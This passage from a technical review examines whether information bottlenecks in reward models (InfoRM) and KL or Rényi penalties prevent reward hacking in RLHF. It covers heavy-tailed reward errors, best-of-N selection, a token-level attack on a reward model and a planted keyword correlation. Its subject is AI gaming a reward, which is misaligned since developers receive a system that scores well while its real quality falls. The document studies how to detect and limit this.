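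Limiting the size of a latent thought also doesn't make its remaining content readable. Chen and colleagues' reconstruction loss addresses this more directly, and it raised accuracy in their experiments. But it guarantees only that a decoder can recover the written step from the thought. The thought may also hold other information, and the answer may depend on that instead. Combining reconstruction with a tight size limit would leave less room for other information, but might reduce accuracy.

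Even then, a designer would need to check that the model uses the readable part of a thought, by editing the thought so that it decodes to a different step and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Aswal and colleagues treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and recommend looking for meaning in any latent thought only after an intervention has shown that it affects what the model does.

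## Do information limits on reward models and policies hold under optimization?

A reward model passes information to a training process, much as written reasoning and latent thoughts pass information to an answer. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, and training changes a language model so that its responses score higher. Developers limit information at two points. An information bottleneck inside the reward model limits what can affect the score, and a KL penalty limits how far the language model can move from where it started.

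### Why training exploits a reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked. If it gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the first response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

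Each ranking holds at most one bit and gives no reason for the preference. If people preferred longer responses because they were more thorough, a reward model might predict the rankings almost as well from length alone. *InfoRM* calls this reward misgeneralization. The error may matter little while the policy writes ordinary responses. But padding a response is easier than making it thorough, so training the policy can raise the score while quality falls, which is called reward hacking. Common signs include excessive caution and long stretches of repetitive text.

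### How InfoRM works

*InfoRM* puts a noisy code Z between the language model that reads the response and a small network that computes the score. Its objective is

maximize I(Z;Y) − β × I(X;Z|Y)

where X is the pair of responses and Y is the human ranking. The second term is the information that the code carries about the responses beyond what the ranking reveals. Because the code depends only on the responses, this term equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), so the objective puts no price on information about preferences.

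The training loss is less selective because it replaces the second term with the rate of each response's code, which bounds all the information the code carries about the response. The loss therefore penalizes relevant and irrelevant details equally per nat, and a detail stays in the code only if it improves the predicted rankings enough to outweigh the penalty.

InfoRM tested its method using a fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. Smaller reward models learned from the gold model's rankings, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong in one version of the test. When a policy trained against a standard reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising. When the reward model had an information bottleneck, both scores kept rising throughout training.

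Real human rankings provide no gold score, so GPT-4 compared the policies' responses instead. On requests for help, it chose the InfoRM policy's response in 54.5% of cases and the standard policy's in 12.0%. When the standard policy had a KL penalty, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%.

### Later results

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with four language models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy, with ties left out.

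| Language model | Helpfulness: InfoRM, standard with KL penalty | Harmlessness: InfoRM, standard with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4%, 9.9% | 34.9%, 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5%, 9.1% | 37.6%, 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1%, 14.7% | 29.7%, 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1%, 12.1% | 25.1%, 27.3% |

InfoRM won easily on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it won narrowly with two models and lost with the other two, possibly because the KL penalty preserves the starting model's caution, while the bottleneck doesn't limit how far the policy moves.

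Miao and colleagues then added such a limit as a penalty. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking usually had codes far from those of the starting model's responses. The penalty grows with this distance, measured relative to how much the starting model's codes vary in each direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reversed the harmlessness result, to 33.9% against 27.1%. The same distance can be used during training to track the share of responses whose codes would be very unlikely under the starting model, as a warning sign. If the code leaves out some feature of a response, the policy can change that feature without affecting the penalty or the warning sign.

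Other methods target irrelevant features without a general penalty on information. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the score from a few active factors and reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.488 to 0.123 on a hard test set. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that cause a preference from those that merely accompany it. On mathematical answers, its average reward hardly changed with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03), while the reward models it was compared with clearly favored shorter answers. Even the direction of a length bias can therefore depend on the task. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an estimated upper bound on the information shared by two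 chosen variables, which training can lower. To use such a bound against a particular bias, a designer has to know about the bias in advance.

### What the penalty removes

Liu and Shukla studied bottlenecked reward models trained on safety rankings. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers just before and after the bottleneck. These networks break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Liu and Shukla then tracked which features survived at different penalty weights. The spurious features disappeared completely, but the safety-relevant features also weakened. On RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models prefer the better response, standard reward models had a higher average score than the best bottlenecked one.

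This roughly matches the linear theory, in which a penalty removes the directions that lower the training loss least and weakens the rest. The lower RewardBench average also fits, because features that matter for general helpfulness may have done little to predict safety rankings. The comparison is only qualitative because Liu and Shukla did not measure how much each feature lowered the loss. A feature that the sparse autoencoder no longer finds may also still be present in a form that the autoencoder doesn't separate.

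The loss doesn't distinguish spurious features from genuine ones, so a spurious feature that predicts the rankings well should survive the penalty. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) created such a feature by training a policy to write two kinds of response to certain prompts: good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.3% of the resulting pairs, only one response contained the keyword, and that response won 99.7% of the time. Recording whether the keyword is present takes at most one bit, while a judgment of quality probably takes more, so a tight limit could even favor the keyword.

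Training against a standard reward model raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to 100%. With InfoRM the share peaked at 59%, but the bottleneck also slowed the improvement in quality. The InfoRM policy reached a win rate of 64% against the starting policy, while a policy trained with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, passed 90%, though all of its responses contained the keyword. The InfoRM reward model still gave higher scores to responses with the keyword.

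Hahm and colleagues also tested four outside reward models that preferred responses without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The keyword still became more common as N grew, because the responses that contained it were better. A perfect filter inside the reward model would not have prevented this. Hahm and colleagues had trained the correlation between the keyword and response quality into the policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces similar correlations.

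### The KL penalty as a limit on average change

Most developers also limit the policy itself. They train it to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The penalty has the same form as the rate, with the starting model as the reference. It is meant to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more reliable.

The divergence is an average over the policy's outputs, so a drastic change to a very rare output can cost little. Suppose that one output has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the starting model and that the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10⁶. Training raises its probability to 0.001 and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. For a rare output raised from probability q to α, the divergence is approximately

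α × ln(α/q) = 0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.02 nats

The average reward rises by 0.001 × 10⁶, or 1,000, but the other 99.9% of the policy's outputs are no better than before. Average caps on channels have the same weakness, since an encoder can meet one by sending everything some of the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. Rewards are heavy-tailed when the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The table shows why heavy tails matter. In every row, training raises the probability of outputs with reward t to 1,000/t, where t is above 1,000, so the average reward rises by about 1,000.

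| Reward t | New probability | Cost if the outputs start at probability 1/t² | Cost if they start at e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 1.5 nats | about 1,000 nats |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.02 nats | about 1,000 nats |
| 10⁹ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 nats | about 1,000 nats |

With the heavy tail, more extreme outputs give the same gain while using less of the information limit. This advantage disappears with the exponential tail because the greater rarity of extreme outputs cancels it.

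For this to harm a real system, the heavy tail has to come from errors in the reward model, not from responses that are actually that good. Training also has to find the outputs with those errors. A run that samples 10 million responses has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing an output with a probability of 10⁻¹² at least once. Training could still reach such an output gradually if similar outputs with smaller errors are more common.

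Kwa and colleagues think this outcome is less likely with a fixed penalty weight, where reward and divergence would probably both grow and true quality might also rise. They are more worried about training with a cap on the divergence, or with a weight that adjusts to hit a target. Once the policy reaches the cap, it can still raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme and lowering quality somewhat elsewhere.

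### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found little evidence of heavy tails in their scores. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under the chat model was about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out much higher scores elsewhere.

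A later attack did produce abnormal scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small language model to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by passing it token numbers directly, without the prompt. Such attacks can produce nonsense that still scores well. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. Skywork's score kept rising as the KL divergence grew, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. The experiment is evidence that optimization can create a heavy tail that doesn't show up in ordinary samples, but it is weaker evidence about normal RLHF, where the reward model sees the prompt and receives text in its usual form.

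Best-of-N sampling allows a more ordinary test, because a larger N puts more pressure on the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens when the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. As N grows:

- With bell-curve errors, the quality of the chosen response approaches the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum.
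- With heavy-tailed errors such as those of a power law, it eventually returns to the average of a random response.

They then checked 65 combinations of learned reward models and tasks whose answers a program could verify. Failures in the tail were rare, and all occurred in code generation.

That is reassuring for moderate selection, but each prompt had only 32 responses. Gui and colleagues prove that when the best of N responses is selected, a defect confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of responses can change average quality by at most about N × δ of its full range. With 32 responses, a defect that affects one response in a thousand can shift the average by only about 3% of that range. Selecting from thousands of responses, or training a policy for a long time, could expose the defect.

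### Light tails do not guarantee good results

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty allows true quality to grow without limit as the penalty weight falls, but only if quality has no upper limit, quality and error are both light-tailed, and error is independent of quality. They doubt the last condition, and suggest that dependence between error and quality explains why quality fell under heavy optimization in earlier experiments even though open reward models look light-tailed.

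*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple case. Suppose that the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow bell curves. Correct answers have the higher average, but the scores of incorrect answers vary more. Best-of-N selection helps at first, until the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

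N = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 samples, but it takes about 270,000 if the second standard deviation is 1.2. A small change in how reliably a reward model scores bad answers can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the failure. Gui and colleagues show that such errors can eventually make selection worse than choosing at random.

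### Penalties that react to rare changes

Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which can close the gap in the KL penalty because it gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. The version of order 2 is ln Σ p²/q, where q is an output's probability under the starting model and p its probability under the policy. Raising an output's probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 gives a Rényi divergence of ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 nats for the KL divergence. With a limit of 0.02 nats on the Rényi divergence, training could raise the probability only to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which would add 0.14 to the average reward instead of 1,000.

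Zhang and colleagues made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps their order. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties it usually rose and leveled off, and the token attack gave a similar result. The Rényi penalties may have been more stable partly because they set a tighter limit, since the experiments used the same penalty weight throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The theoretical guarantee covers only reward tails that fall like e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which excludes power laws. It also bounds only the growth of the learned reward, not the loss of true quality.

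Kwa and colleagues point to capping the reward as a simpler remedy. If no output could score above 10, raising one output's probability to 0.001 would add at most about 0.01 to the average reward, provided typical rewards are near zero. But a cap can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter. A stock-trading system with rewards capped in both directions would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderately large one.
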